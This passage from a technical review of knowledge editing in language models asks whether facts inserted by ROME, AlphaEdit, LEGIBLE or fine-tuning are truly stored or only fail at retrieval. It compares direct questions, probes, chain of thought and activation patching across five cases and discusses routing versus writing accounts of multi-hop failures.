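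The definitions create part of the gap, because one success in two is much easier than four in four. A model that had a 90% chance of passing any question about any fact would count as encoding 99% of the facts but knowing only 66% of them, even though storing and recalling were equally reliable. But uniform errors wouldn't concentrate on reversed questions and obscure facts. They also wouldn't explain why thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that reasoning-optimized models couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded.

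### What carries over to inserted facts

An inserted fact passes this encoding test almost automatically, because the test uses the training text as its context. Allen-Zhu and Li's model completed its biographies almost perfectly but failed most direct questions about the same people. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* would classify this as a recall failure. Yet the probes showed that the model had not linked most attributes to the person's name, so it is a storage failure under the definition at the start of this section. Completing the original text shows that the model memorized the text, but not that it stored the fact in a usable form.

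The percentages don't apply to inserted facts either. Wikipedia facts usually appear in many documents, while an inserted fact may appear in one sentence and a few paraphrases. If obscure facts are harder to recall, inserted ones are probably harder still.

Gekhman and colleagues found models that could recognize an answer without being able to say it, so a wrong output is poor evidence that the fact was never stored. Fine-tuned models, by contrast, usually say the new answer readily but can't use it. Neither study tested consequences, and Gekhman and colleagues list the omission of related facts as a limitation.

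### The tests applied to five cases

The table applies the tests to the main cases from earlier sections. The biographies are those with one version per person, and a dash marks a missing result.

| Test | ROME edit | Biographies | Fictional spouses | Drug facts | Citizenship edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Passes, including paraphrases | Fails | Passes in trained wordings | Passes in trained wordings | Passes |
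| Choosing or ranking answers | New object beats old one | – | Two-hop answers at chance | – | – |
| Second hop asked by name | Usually passes | Not applicable | Passes | Passes | Usually passes |
| Chain of thought | Helps on short chains | – | Passes | Helps in part | – |
| Hidden state | New value enters at the subject's name | Employer missing at the name | Bridge appears only for practiced couples | – | Bridge usually closer to the old country |
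| Patching | – | – | – | Own states recover up to half | A supplied state restores most answers |
| Diagnosis | Retrieval, if the question omits the name | Storage | Undecided | Retrieval in up to half of cases | Disputed |

The ROME edit counts as stored because the model can use the fact beyond the trained sentence, both when the subject goes by another name and often when the fact is the first step of a multi-step question. The edit fails when the question describes the subject without naming it. Whether the facts about the fictional spouses were stored remains undecided. Chain of thought worked, so the model had learned more than the sentences, but nobody reported moving the model's own internal states between layers.

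### A routing problem or a writing problem?

Dai and colleagues call the gap between recalling and using a new fact "a routing problem, not a capacity one". Shi argues that "the reasoning is intact and the writing is wrong". They agree that the model can still carry out the second step and that the middle layers receive the wrong state, but disagree about whether the right information exists elsewhere in the network. If it does, moving it should be enough, but if fine-tuning never produced a usable representation of the new country, the model needs different training.

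The best evidence for routing is that the drug and gene patches brought in nothing from outside the model except the choice of layers.

Shi's best evidence for the other account is that supplying the new country's state at the bridge phrase restored many answers. Conversely, in models trained with LEGIBLE, putting the old country's state back at the bridge phrase lowered accuracy from 0.51–0.53 to 0.12–0.31.

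The models' errors are harder to classify as failures of writing or retrieval. After fine-tuning or training on CaKE's data, 25% to 56% of the wrong answers were the inserted country, for example "Japan" in place of its head of state. So the new fact was active when the model answered, but the model output the country instead of using it for a second lookup. The country may have been retrieved too late for that lookup, as a routing account would predict. Or training may only have made "Japan" more likely whenever the person's name appears, which would be a writing failure.

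The two studies also examined different problems, so each may be right about its own case. Dai and colleagues inserted both facts and patched the first entity in the question. Shi inserted one fact, relied on well-known second facts, and patched the bridge entity.

AlphaEdit makes the routing and writing accounts harder to separate. It changes early layers at the subject's name and has no term for the bridge phrase, but the state at the bridge was still closer to the new entity than to the old one in 68% of the reading window on Qwen2.5. Accuracy on Shi's 213 questions was 0.53. LEGIBLE with a much smaller weight on its added loss gave 67% and 0.51. The two methods produced similar bridge states and accuracy despite training different weights toward different targets. Routing and writing may therefore describe the same path, one starting from the changed weights and the other from the state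 that later layers receive.

Self-patching the citizenship models, with layers fixed in advance, would help settle the question, but neither study reports this test. If moving a model's own states into the reading window restored about as many answers as Shi's supplied state did, the information was already in the network. If it restored few, fine-tuning probably had not stored the country in a form the second lookup can use.

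### Stored for which reader?

Whether a fact counts as stored in the weights depends on the key used to read them. In the toy example of a ROME edit, the same edited matrix gave "Rome" when the prompt named the tower and "Paris" when the prompt described it, because the two prompts produced different keys.

A test of whether a fact is stored must limit how the fact is read out, or every fact will pass. A prompt can contain the answer, a probe can learn it during its own training, and a patch can carry it in from another model. Gekhman and colleagues limit probes by requiring that the scoring function not be fitted to the fact under test. The same rule could cover the other tests if prompts omitted the answer and patches used the edited model's own states, at layers chosen using other facts.

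Under this rule, whether a fact is "stored" can be tested, but the answer depends on how the fact is read out. The biographies count as stored if the test is whether the model can continue the text, but not if it is a linear probe at the person's name. Calling a failure one of retrieval then means predicting that one change to how the model reads, chosen on some facts, will also work on others without further training. The best-patch scores for the drug and gene facts don't test this prediction, because the search picked the layers separately for each question. Choosing the layers on half of those questions and scoring the other half would test it without training another model.
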